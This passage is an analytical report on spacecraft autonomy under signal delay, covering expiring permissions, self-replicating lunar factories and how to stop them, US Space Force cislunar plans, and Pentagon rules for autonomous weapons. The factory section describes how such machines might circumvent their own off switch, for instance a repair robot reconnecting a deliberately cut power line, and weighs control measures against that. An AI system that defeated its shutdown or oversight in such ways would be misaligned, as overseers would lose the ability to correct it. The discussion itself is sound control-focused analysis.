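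A permission could expire on a set date or when the facts behind it no longer hold. For example, a rover might be allowed to drive through a corridor only while it knows its position to within 20 meters, and would have to stop if the error grew beyond that. After recovering its position, it could continue inside the corridor without asking Earth, but it could not enter ground that nobody had examined. The article warns against making permissions too narrow, because a craft might then miss a brief event it had the instruments to observe.

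Expiry when the facts change is harder to implement than expiry on a date, because it needs software that can detect the change, while a date needs only a reliable clock. Schiaparelli's software had the wrong estimate of the lander's orientation, so a rule that depended on orientation could have failed too. A craft should therefore have some limits that do not depend on its own estimate of the situation, such as a fixed amount of fuel for a given period.

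When contact returns, the craft and the ground would compare records before the ground sends new instructions with serious consequences. They would check which commands the craft had carried out or rejected, which permissions had expired, and whether old instructions conflicted with what it had done since. For each decision, the craft would record the rule it followed, the sensor data it used, its software version and its remaining resources.

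Suppose a spacecraft may use ten units of fuel without further approval and loses contact before using any. While out of contact, it uses six units to avoid a hazard. Controllers on the ground don't know this and send a command to use five. If the craft obeys, it will have used eleven units, exceeding its limit. To prevent this, engineers could number each change in the craft's state and label each command with the number of the state it was based on. The craft would reject any command with an old number and send back its current record.

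Eurasia Review notes that communication networks alone do not solve this problem. The Bundle Protocol, a set of rules for networks with long delays and frequent interruptions, can store a message until a link is available and delete it after a set time. But a command that arrives before it expires can still be wrong for what the spacecraft is doing by then.

If the ground has to see the craft's state before sending a new command, comparing records takes at least one round trip. In a shorter emergency, the craft would have to keep following its existing permission. People would also need time to understand a long record. Frost warned that short periods of autonomy could be worse than none if operators then needed a long time to work out the spacecraft's state and how it got there. A clear record should reduce that work, but operators would still have to check whether the software's account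 of its decisions was correct.

Without a receiver, Autonomy-1 could carry out only part of this proposal. Its permissions could expire on dates set before launch, and AstroForge could learn from its data what Solo had decided and why. But the company could not renew a permission, correct a record or withdraw Solo's authority. If the data revealed a dangerous error on the first day, engineers could fix the software only for the next spacecraft.

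## Self-expanding factories in space and the order to stop

A software error in AstroForge's Autonomy-1 could affect only one spacecraft, but an error in a factory that builds copies of itself could pass to every copy, and the copies could keep multiplying until an order to stop arrived. Engineers have proposed such factories for the Moon and the asteroid belt because a small machine launched from Earth could use local rock and sunlight to grow into an industry. Nobody has built one, but the growth is simple enough that we can calculate how much a signal delay would matter.

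### The lunar factory of 1980

In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered engineers and academics at the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks to study automation in space. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), includes a design for a lunar factory that would make useful products and copies of itself.

The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into paving slabs, then lay the slabs as a round platform 120 meters across. Other robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. Chemical plants would extract metals and other materials, workshops would turn them into parts, and assembly robots would build machines from the parts, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one complete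 copy.

The team wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years". That figure depends on two generous assumptions. If each factory builds one copy per working year, the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

That gives 512 factories after ten working years, together producing 51,200 tons a year. The team reached a million tons by assuming that all the factories would work together on each new one. N factories would then finish a copy in 1/N of a year, and their number would grow about 2.7-fold each year instead of doubling. The team also counted two calendar years for every working year in its table, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. Reaching a million tons would therefore take 20 calendar years, and each simple doubling would take two years rather than one.

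Growth could not continue at that rate for long. About three billion seeds would cover the whole Moon, and simple doubling would produce that many in about 65 years. Well before then, factories in the middle of the field would have no free ground next to them. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that machines wear out and that owners might switch them to other work once they had enough machines. In another design from the 1980 study, each factory would make three copies and then start making products, and copying would end after three generations, with 40 factories. The team also saw a physical reason to stop early, because even small gas leaks from millions of factories could give the Moon enough of an atmosphere to disrupt equipment that needs a vacuum.

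### Operators on Earth

The team focused on a factory that would run without people because this was the harder technical problem, not because the Moon was too far away. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study also allowed for workers on Earth controlling the machines directly, an on-site computer handling routine work under human supervision, or people living in the factory.

The Lunokhod crews had already shown that people on Earth could steer machines on the Moon, but a growing industry would need more and more operators. If one factory needed 20, 512 factories would need more than 10,000. The owners would therefore have to automate as the industry grew, even if signals arrived instantly.

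In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed a smaller start in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*. They estimated that landing about 12 metric tons of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years could be enough to start the industry. The first machines would rely on parts from Earth, and later ones would make more of their own. People would operate the equipment remotely at first. The machines would then become fully autonomous so that the industry could spread to the asteroid belt, where a signal's round trip can take an hour. As the industry stopped needing instructions and supplies from Earth, people would gradually lose two means of controlling it.

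Existing hardware falls far short of these plans. The 1980 team proposed testing in four stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, then make other products as well, then produce its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from raw minerals. Nobody has completed the last stage. In 2014 a 3D printer on the International Space Station made a faceplate for its own print head, but it could not make its motors or electronics. Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada is developing a self-copying machine for the Moon. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) reports that the group had 3D-printed electric motors but not yet the active parts of a computer.

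More recent work covers separate parts of the task. Blue Origin reported in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, and in 2025 it announced an automated demonstration on Earth for 2026. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt to unfamiliar worlds, still lists manufacturing by the spacecraft itself among the "more radical approaches".

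### Growth before the order arrives

Suppose a factory sends Earth a report of a problem, and people reply at once with an order to stop. If t is the signal's round-trip time and D is the time the factory takes to double in size, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(t / D)

The table assumes a doubling time of one year, which is twice as fast as simple doubling in the 1980 study.

| Location of the factory | Round-trip time | Growth before the order arrives |
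|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.56 s | 0.000006 percent |
| Asteroid belt, far side of the Sun | 1 h | 0.008 percent |
| Neptune | 8 h 20 min | 0.07 percent |
| Distance of Voyager 1 | 48 h | 0.4 percent |
| Nearest star, 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 360-fold |
| Star 10 light-years away | 20 years | 1,050,000-fold |

A 100-ton factory that doubles in mass every year would add about 8 kilograms in an hour. Signal delay is therefore a weak obstacle to stopping a factory anywhere in the solar system, unless the factory can double within hours or days. The people who give the order could easily cause a longer delay. If they took six months to agree, the factory would grow by 41 percent, about 5,000 times as much as during an hour's signal delay.

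Over interstellar distances, the delay becomes a strong obstacle to stopping a factory. People on Earth would see a factory ten light-years away as it was ten years earlier. If it doubled every year, it would already be about 1,000 times as large as in their latest report when they sent the order, and it would grow another 1,000-fold before the order arrived. A 100-ton seed would by then have grown to about 100 million tons. That is only 24 times the estimated mass of Dimorphos, the small asteroid that DART struck, so a lack of rock would not necessarily have stopped the growth. But the result depends heavily on the doubling time. A factory that doubled every two years would grow about 1,000-fold in the same 20 years.

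### When the order fails

A stop order can fail even if it arrives in time. The 1980 team wanted controllers to be able to cut the main power line of one factory, a group or all of them with a signal sent over a special channel. The team considered this comparatively easy because a factory would generate its power in one place, whereas every cell in a living body produces its own energy. It expected more trouble from self-copying machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, because people might lose control of them once there were many.

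The team then listed four abilities a machine might need to get around its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own parts. A machine that lacked any one of them probably could not do it, but the team did not know whether all four would be enough.

A lunar factory would need some of these abilities for ordinary maintenance. A repair robot might reconnect a power line that controllers had cut on purpose, because it is programmed to restore lost power. Engineers could leave the switch out of the factory's stored blueprint, but Freitas and Gilbreath doubt that this would help, because a machine can in principle copy itself by examining its own structure.

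In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), von Tiesenhausen, one of the factory's designers, proposed that the factory's control system should ignore outside signals below certain thresholds so that its surroundings would not disturb it. A stop order would have to exceed those thresholds. The factories were to stop growing once they reached their planned capacity, but he left open how far people could intervene, at what points and by what means.

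Factories would also have to reject false orders. The 1980 team warned that an unfriendly country might send fake signals or introduce malicious software. Loose checks would let anyone who learned the code shut down the whole industry, but strict checks could block a genuine stop order if the factory's stored codes were damaged.

People might also hesitate to send the order. In 1980, the team was already asking whether anyone could still unplug all the world's computers. If Earth depended on lunar factories for energy or goods, stopping them could do more harm than a minor fault would, so their owners would have reason to wait for better evidence.

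Waiting makes the problem worse because growth continues, and the problem may already be old when people discover it. Unplanned growth is hard to notice in an industry that is supposed to grow. Suppose the industry is meant to double every 12 months, but a fault shortens this to 11. It will be only 6.5 percent larger than planned after one year, and 37 percent larger after five. A much larger error could stay hidden if the only evidence comes from the factories' own reports, because a computer that miscounts the copies will also send the wrong number to Earth.

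Copying can also introduce errors into the instructions. The 1980 team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, write that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion. At that rate, each copy would have about 272 wrong bits. At the rate they consider desirable, one in a million billion, only about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, but that is still about 270 in every million copies.

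Most such errors would have no effect or would break something. The dangerous ones would make a factory copy itself more often, since its descendants would inherit the change and could eventually outnumber the rest. Suppose one factory in a thousand doubles every year while the others double every two years. Its descendants would equal the others in number after about 20 years. That leaves plenty of time to send a signal from Earth, but people would have to check individual factories, not only total output, to notice the change.

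### Limits that need no signal

Ellery and Eiben propose controlling the factories' growth by withholding materials. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the machine they describe would need salt from Earth to make magnets, glass, silicone and other materials. If shipments stopped, the factories would eventually stop copying themselves, even if they could not receive an order to stop or failed to carry it out. A government that supervised the owner could halt the shipments without contacting the machines. A depot at the Moon's south pole would allow similar control over tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material.

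Studies available to the 1980 team suggested that a space factory could supply 90 to 96 percent of its own needs and would have to import the rest, such as microchips and ball bearings. The team wanted to close that gap, but Ellery and Eiben would deliberately keep part of it open as a means of control. This can be expensive. If each 100-ton copy needed 4 to 10 tons from Earth, 512 factories each building one copy a year would need roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tons of imports a year. Salt would probably be a cheaper means of control than a full set of missing parts, but it would be easier to recycle or buy elsewhere.

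Factories could also stockpile supplies. If each had enough for two more copies, the number of factories could still triple after the last shipment. Ellery and Eiben concede that supply depots would become bottlenecks as the number of factories grew, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. They considered making all the machines in one central plant, which would be easier to control, but rejected this as impractical because it would remove much of the benefit of self-copying.

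A limit on copying can also be built into the machine. The 1980 team suggested instructions that would end copying after a set number of generations. Ellery proposes a physical version, a row of blank memory cells that a machine shortens by one before each round of copying. The copies inherit the shorter row, and copying ends when no cells remain. If every machine builds two copies per generation, the population triples each time and reaches about 1.6 million after 13 generations. A counting error that allowed one more generation would bring it to 4.8 million.

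Ellery's design needs another counter to limit each machine to two copies per generation. He acknowledges that if this counter failed, copying could run out of control, much as cell division does in cancer. As a backup, he suggests a computer virus that would disable a machine's control circuits if the machine started a third copy. Machines would have to copy this safeguard correctly too, and it might activate by mistake.

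Independent inspection would help people discover a problem sooner. A satellite with its own cameras, heat sensors and radio link could count factories and measure their waste heat without relying on their reports. It could not detect an altered program until a factory behaved differently, and it might miss a covered stockpile. One satellite might keep up with 40 factories on the Moon, but a million factories spread across the asteroid belt would require many satellites. If the factories built those satellites, the inspection would no longer be independent.

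The 1980 team also considered "predator" machines that would take surplus factories apart. It argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population of factories if they worked much faster than the factories copied themselves. This works only if the predators start early enough. Ten predators that each dismantled 100 factories a year could stop a population of about 1,400 from growing if it would otherwise double every year, but a larger population would keep growing. The team noted that people would have to control the predators carefully.

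Ellery and Eiben would prevent much of the danger by using error-correcting codes and control programs that cannot learn. But no two manufactured machines are exactly alike, so their controls may need some adjustment. They are skeptical of allowing a limited amount of learning or evolution, because "partial control is no control" and gives people a false sense of safety. Their warning is reasonable, but partial control can still help. A limit that only lengthened the doubling time from one year to two would reduce growth over 20 years from a million-fold to a thousand-fold.

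Most of these remedies fail for interstellar probes. A self-copying probe would have to find all its materials locally, so nobody could withhold them, and an inspector's report would take years to reach Earth. Permissions that expire would also be difficult to use. At ten light-years, a permission would have to last 20 years for Earth to see how it had worked before renewing it, and probes that double every year could multiply a million-fold in that time. A three-year permission would limit growth to eightfold before it expired, but Earth would have to send the next several renewals before learning what the probe had done with the first.

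Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no intelligent species would be irresponsible enough to release self-copying machines into the galaxy. Ellery cites their argument but thinks these machines are too valuable for people to give up. His reasoning is more convincing for machines on the Moon, where the owners could collect the products, than for a probe ten light-years away that could send back little except information.

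## The US Space Force's plans for autonomous spacecraft between Earth and the Moon

The US military is asking companies about autonomous spacecraft for the Space Force to use in cislunar space, which begins beyond geosynchronous orbit and extends somewhat past the Moon. When the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, requested software for such spacecraft in November 2026, it cited communication latencies, or signal delays. But a signal takes only 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the delay alone would seldom prevent a person from responding in time.

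### How the plans developed in 2026

Officers had argued for years over whether cislunar space had much military value. Wilson (2024) cites the scholar James Holmes, who saw a divide between officers who wanted to turn toward the region and more traditional ones who wanted to concentrate on operations around Earth. In January 2026 the Space Force's second in command, Gen. Shawn Bratton, wanted the service to think more about the Moon. The service's small size had limited its ability to do so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vice Chief*. Maj. Gen. Stephen Purdy, who oversees the service's purchases of advanced technology, later recalled being told that month not to discuss cislunar plans.

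Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force ‘Serious’ About Planning for Cislunar Operations* reported in March that the Space Force had previously devoted little planning, money or staff to cislunar operations. A White House order of December 2025 helped to change this. It called for the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030 and described the military's responsibilities in space as extending to the cislunar region.

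In mid-April, Purdy announced a Cislunar Coordination Office under Jaime Stearns, who had led the Oracle satellite project at the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to ExecutiveGov, the office started in May and is refining a road map covering surveillance, communications and a common time standard for the Moon. It also keeps a list of unfunded needs, some of which would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

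In September, senior US officials began to speak openly about fighting in cislunar space. On September 14, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the United States had weapons in orbit, according to Global Times' *US consecutive space militarization moves expose hegemonic ambitions, widen governance deficit*. Two days later, Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference that American forces must be ready to fight "from the seabed to cislunar space". China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop expanding military preparations in space, according to *US troops must prepare to fight around the moon*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News.

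In Colorado in October, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, included cislunar systems among the equipment that planners were considering for the next five to 20 years, according to Report's *Pentagon exploring military use of cislunar systems* (2026). On October 20, in Dayton, Ohio, he said that whoever controls the undersea and cislunar regions will "control the next fight".

### What the Space Force has asked for

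The day after Hegseth's speech in Dayton, Purdy announced two requests for information from industry. These requests do not commit the government to buy anything. He wanted commercial equipment that the service could field by the end of fiscal year 2029, and he would not pay companies to do new research.

The first request, published on November 2, was for up to five satellites. The Space Force called them "seed vehicles" because they would help it decide how to buy a possible larger constellation. They should be ready to launch by late 2029 and begin operating by 2031. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that companies had until November 24 to reply and that the service might award up to five design contracts, with the first money available in early 2027.

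Each satellite would carry equipment supplied by the government. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Cislunar Space System Under Consideration* put the initial system's payload at more than 2.2 tons, or about 2,000 kilograms if these are US tons. The Space Force wants engines that can keep a satellite in its orbit or move it to another, and AI and computers that let it operate autonomously for long periods.

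The notice does not specify the payload. Officials have named surveillance, navigation and communications as their interests in the region, and have not mentioned weapons. The government could choose the payload later, so an armed satellite remains possible, but the plan is not evidence of one.

The software request followed on November 9. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants AI for cislunar space vehicles* (2026), the department wants "flight-ready" programs that can hold a spacecraft in its orbit, find efficient routes and avoid hazards. In October, Purdy had also said that spacecraft should manage hardware failures, process sensor data and adjust their missions as conditions changed. Civil spacecraft such as Perseverance already do much of this.

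AFRL also planned a technology challenge for November to speed up development of cislunar systems. *AFRL Plans to Award $30M for Cislunar Operations Project* (Albon, 2026) gives the challenge's budget as $30 million.

### Searching a larger region

The distances in cislunar space hinder surveillance much more than communication. According to AFRL, cislunar space has 1,728 times the volume of the region inside geosynchronous orbit. Since 1,728 is 12 cubed, AFRL must be counting a region that extends 12 times as far from Earth's center, or about 500,000 kilometers. A signal to the edge of that region takes roughly 12 times as long as one to geosynchronous orbit, but observers have 1,728 times as much space to search. An object near the Moon also looks more than 100 times fainter from Earth than the same object in geosynchronous orbit.

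Lt. Gen. John Shaw, then deputy commander of US Space Command, called this problem the "tyranny of volume" in 2022. In remarks reported by SpaceNews, he worried that the military would miss debris, interference and deliberate threats. He wanted spacecraft that could avoid debris and threats without instructions from Earth, but also a balance between autonomy and human oversight.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Begins Charting Military Presence in Cislunar Space* (2026) describes the planned satellites as a way to fill a growing blind spot. AFRL's Oracle project will test part of the solution with Oracle Prime, a satellite that is to operate about 326,000 kilometers from Earth, near a point where the gravity of Earth and the Moon lets a spacecraft stay between them with little fuel. James Frith, the project's lead scientist, said in Breaking Defense's *With eyes on future NASA moon base,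 Space Force launches cislunar acquisition* (2026) that its camera would search without advance information about where to look. It would have to distinguish debris from about ten working satellites in the region, all of them very dim from so far away. Oracle Prime has a planned life of only two years and will spend much of that time traveling to its position.

A second satellite, Oracle-M, is in preparation. Gen. Stephen Whiting, the commander of Space Command, told reporters that the United States did not want to be "surprised" in cislunar space, Aviation Week reported. The launch of a prototype tracking satellite has since slipped to mid-2027 because the launch provider changed, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026).

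Purdy attributes the new urgency to China's activity. China launched Queqiao-2, a relay satellite in orbit around the Moon, in 2024, and it plans to build a permanent lunar base with Russia in the 2030s. It has also proposed 30 small satellites, some in orbit around the Moon and others in a long elliptical orbit near one of the points where the gravity of Earth and the Moon balances. UA.News' *US Space Force plans cislunar technology requests* reports that experts think the satellites would watch the region, although China has presented them as a scientific experiment. The satellites could do both, and the label "experiment" reveals little about how either country would use what its satellites see, since AFRL also calls Oracle an experiment.

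### A thousand seconds of warning

Suppose a satellite detects an object 1,000 kilometers away that is closing at one kilometer per second. If neither changes course, they will meet in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

The satellite needs part of that time to get out of the way. If it accelerates sideways at a, it takes

m = √(2d / a)

seconds to move a distance d. Assume that the satellite has to move one kilometer and can accelerate at 0.01 meters per second squared, about ten times as fast as DART. The maneuver then takes 447 seconds. The table shows how much of the remaining time people on Earth could use to decide, assuming that contact is continuous.

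| Satellite's location | Round-trip time | Share of the 1,000 seconds | Time left for people to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geosynchronous orbit | 0.24 s | 0.02 percent | 9 min 13 s |
| Near the Moon | 2.6 s | 0.3 percent | 9 min 10 s |
| Mars at its nearest | 6 min | 37 percent | 3 min |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 min | 268 percent | None |

Moving the satellite from geosynchronous orbit to the Moon adds about two seconds to the signal's round trip. At Mars, operators may be unable to make the decision in time, because the round trip alone takes longer than the 1,000 seconds available whenever Mars is more than 150 million kilometers away. If the satellite also needs 447 seconds to maneuver, that limit falls to 83 million kilometers.

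The same calculation shows how early somebody has to notice the object. If v is the closing speed, T the round-trip time and h the time people need to decide, they must see it at a distance of at least

R = v · (T + h + m)

If people need five minutes to decide, an object must be first seen at least 750 kilometers or so from a satellite near the Moon for the satellite to move a full kilometer in time. In geosynchronous orbit, the distance is about 747 kilometers. Onboard software that decided instantly would need only 447 kilometers. Onboard evasion would therefore help a satellite near the Moon with objects first seen between 447 and 750 kilometers away. People have time to decide about objects farther out, and even an instant reaction is too late to move a full kilometer if the object is closer. Signal delay accounts for less than three kilometers of that 303-kilometer band, and the five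 minutes people need account for the rest.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. A satellite avoiding debris on a well-known path might need to move only 100 meters, which would take 141 seconds. A faster object would leave less warning time, and one that could steer might follow the satellite when it dodged. The satellite might then have to make its last turn a few seconds before impact, when a delay of 2.6 seconds could matter a great deal. The delay could also matter during docking or close-range inspection, when a spacecraft has to make continuous small corrections. The Air Force's reference to latencies is reasonable for these tasks.

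### The light-time argument in geosynchronous orbit

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 essay in The Space Review, makes a much stronger claim about signal delay. It describes an American early warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that detects an approaching threat and has "mere seconds" to move or defend itself. The essay argues that a "massive light-time delay" helps make human control physically impossible.

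If the warning lasted ten seconds, the signal's round trip would take 0.24 seconds, leaving people 9.76 seconds to read the data, agree on what it meant and get approval. They would almost certainly fail even with the full ten seconds, so distance is not what prevents them from deciding. At Mars, by contrast, instant signals would make many impossible decisions manageable.

The essay contrasts space with land, sea and air, where it considers human approval of weapons feasible. But American crews have long flown armed drones on other continents through satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Commands go up to the satellite and down to the drone, and video returns the same way, which takes about half a second in total. This is twice the round-trip delay to a satellite in that orbit. The delay can make landing difficult, so crews near the runway have often handled takeoff and landing, but it does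 not prevent a person from approving an attack.

Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, even though their operators are on board and signal delay is practically zero. The guns are automatic because the missiles leave so little time to react, and a short warning would create the same problem for a satellite.

Such a short warning is unlikely in the essay's example unless surveillance has failed. The essay calls the threat "co-orbital", meaning that it shares nearly the same orbit as its target, and such objects usually drift toward each other slowly. At ten meters per second, an object would need more than a day to cover 1,000 kilometers. An object rising from low Earth orbit along the usual path to geosynchronous orbit could arrive faster, at about 1.5 kilometers per second. Even then, the warning would be as short as ten seconds only if nobody noticed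 the object until it was 15 kilometers away.

The essay rightly includes the time people need to analyze the threat and obtain approval. It also mentions jamming, which it describes as a signal delay that "stretches into practical infinity". Jamming differs from delay in practice, because a stronger transmitter or a better antenna may defeat a jammer but cannot shorten a signal delay. The essay's case for deciding a machine's authority in advance does not depend on light time, and jamming and the time needed for analysis and approval support it better.

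### Better reasons for autonomy

Late detection is probably the most serious of these causes, because no decision can begin before somebody sees the threat. More sensors would help, especially ones close to the spacecraft they protect. The Space Force is already trying this in geosynchronous orbit. In April 2026 it chose 14 companies to compete to build maneuverable satellites to watch activity there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Picks 14 Firms to Compete to Build Reconnaissance Satellites*. The contract could be worth up to $1.8 billion. Onboard software can sort images faster than people can, but it cannot help with an object that no sensor has detected.

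A nearby jammer has a large advantage over a distant ground station, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer 1,000 kilometers from a satellite near the Moon would deliver about 148,000 times as much power to it as the same transmitter on Earth. Ground stations make up part of this difference with huge antennas and powerful transmitters. A friendly relay 10,000 kilometers from the satellite would reduce the jammer's advantage to a factor of 100, all else being equal, and a narrow antenna beam could reduce it further. But the opponent could also jam or attack the relay, so the satellite would still need instructions for what to do if it lost all contact.

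Ordinary gaps in contact are easier to fix. Orion spent 40 minutes out of contact behind the Moon, more than twice the length of the 1,000-second encounter, but a relay could close such a gap. Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said in April that cislunar communications had to be continuous and "low latency". Relays and more antennas could make them continuous, and better ground networks could remove some of the processing delay. Purdy regards lunar communications and navigation as NASA's responsibility, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Sets Up Office to Coordinate Cislunar Programs*, so the Space Force will depend partly on NASA for the relays.

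Too many satellites can also overwhelm their operators. Suppose each satellite raises one alert a day, at a random time, that takes an operator ten minutes to assess. A single operator is busy about 3 percent of the time with five satellites and 69 percent of the time with 100, when most new alerts have to wait. If three operators share the work for 100 satellites, all of them are busy at once only about 4 percent of the time.

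Filling one position around the clock takes about five people, so the two extra positions would need about ten. The Space Force wants to double to roughly 25,000 members over five years, and it could assign some of them to this work. However, alerts would cluster during an attack. An opponent who approached 20 satellites at once could overwhelm any reasonable number of operators, which is a strong argument for letting the satellites begin to evade by themselves.

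Approval can take longer than all the technical steps combined. If three levels of command each needed four minutes to consider a request to move a satellite, approval would take 12 minutes, longer than the nine that remain in the encounter near the Moon. If a commander had already authorized the officer on duty to order evasions, the decision would take four minutes and could arrive in time. So a commander can delegate authority to another person before delegating any to software.

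| Obstacle to a human decision | Size in these examples | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travel to the Moon and back | 2.6 s | Operators closer to the Moon |
| Passage behind the Moon | 40 min | Relays |
| Too many satellites for one operator | Busy 69 percent of the time | More staff, software that sorts alerts |
| Three levels of approval | 12 min | Authority for the officer on duty |
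| Jamming | As long as the jammer works | Nearby relays and narrow beams, in part |
| Late detection | Depends on the sensors | More sensors, closer to the satellites |

These improvements cost money and take time, and some of them could fail during a war. Onboard autonomy may well be cheaper for a large constellation. Commanders would have to justify choosing it on grounds of budget and risk, because physics does not force the choice.

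### Evasion and attack

Letting a satellite move itself is also very different from letting it attack, because operators could usually correct a mistaken move but could not restore a foreign satellite that their own had destroyed in error. In the example above, the evasion changes the satellite's speed by 4.5 meters per second, and stopping the resulting drift takes at least as much again. A typical geosynchronous satellite uses enough propellant each year to change its speed by about 50 meters per second just to hold its position, so one false alarm would use up around two months' worth. The move might also interrupt the satellite's service or take it closer to another satellite.

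An opponent could also exploit automatic evasion by repeatedly sending an object toward the satellite and turning it away at the last moment. This could make the satellite waste propellant or move out of position. Six of these feints would use up a year's supply of propellant. Commanders could limit how much the software may use before a person reviews the situation, but a satellite that had reached its limit would be easier to hit.

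Evasion and attack software share much of the same mathematics because both have to track an object and predict how closely it will pass. DART's program used that prediction to reduce the miss distance to almost nothing, while an evading satellite would use it to increase the distance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a satellite's navigation software alone whether it is meant for defense. Attack software also has to determine whether an object is a legitimate target, which is unnecessary for evasion because a satellite should avoid debris and hostile spacecraft alike.

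The Space Force's research requests before 2026 covered more than navigation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025) lists autonomous maneuvers to avoid collisions and a method for keeping the most important equipment powered "under duress". HigherGov's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)*, a listing of the same research topic, adds "predictive threat analytics and orchestrated response". That response could involve moving several satellites out of danger, warning their operators or striking back. The same list includes a request for better "do-no-harm" software for close approaches, which suggests an interest in safe navigation. The wording shows an interest in automated responses to threats but does not establish that the service wanted software to choose targets.

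Evasion may not be enough against a hostile spacecraft that can accelerate faster than its target, because it can follow every turn. The target may then survive only by disabling the attacker. This is the most persuasive case for an autonomous weapon in cislunar space, but signal delay does little to strengthen it. Near the Moon, if a defensive weapon needed one minute to work, people would have more than 15 minutes of the 1,000 seconds to decide whether to use it, six minutes longer than they would have to order the slow evasion.

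## Rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators

If the Space Force put a weapon on a satellite and let software choose its targets, the main American policy on that weapon would be Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive, an internal order rather than a law, covers armed systems in space as well as on Earth. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. It does not cover unarmed craft, such as a satellite that could only move out of danger.

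### Who chooses the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that people can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

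The definitions depend on who picks the target. A weapon that guided itself as DART did would still be semi-autonomous if a commander had named the satellite it was to hit. It would be autonomous if it could attack any satellite of a certain model. The 2023 version made this clearer by limiting a "specific target group" to a particular formation, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the directive's most significant clarification. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

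None of the definitions limits how long a weapon may be out of contact. A semi-autonomous weapon could coast toward its named target for months and still be classed as semi-autonomous, even if the target changed owners along the way.

Distance affects whether a weapon counts as operator-supervised. Suppose a defensive weapon takes one minute from choosing a target to hitting it. Near the Moon, a signal's round trip takes 2.6 seconds, so an operator on Earth has about 57 seconds to stop the attack. Near Mars, with a delay of 20 minutes each way, the operator learns which target the weapon chose 19 minutes after the hit. The same weapon would therefore be operator-supervised near the Moon but not near Mars.

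This could decide who has to approve the weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons, but not operator-supervised ones that defend certain sites and craft against objects such as missiles. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed "vehicles and/or vessels", without specifying whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. If it does, an armed escort for a satellite might need no senior review near the Moon but would need it near Mars.

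### Human judgment and senior review

Both versions of the directive require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The wording does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise judgment before launch by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

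Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version's definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required a weapon to complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version added a geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and place. A weapon that can't stay within its limits must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator, so one that has lost contact must end the attack. Because everything in orbit keeps moving, commanders would have to define the area differently in space, for example as a distance from a named satellite.

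Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. They check that engineers have planned or completed realistic tests, including tests against an enemy's countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before the weapon enters service, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. A weapon with no command receiver, like the spacecraft AstroForge plans, would fail this requirement. A substantial change in the weapon's surroundings requires a new review, so moving a weapon from Earth orbit to Mars would probably require one.

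The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an emergency. The 2012 waiver clause explicitly preserved the legal review. The 2023 clause omits it, but a separate paragraph still requires one. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

### What changed about lost contact

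The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft so that, if communications weakened or failed, the weapons would attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. The 2023 version leaves this rule out, which is the clearest difference between the two versions on what a weapon may do when its link fails.

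| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
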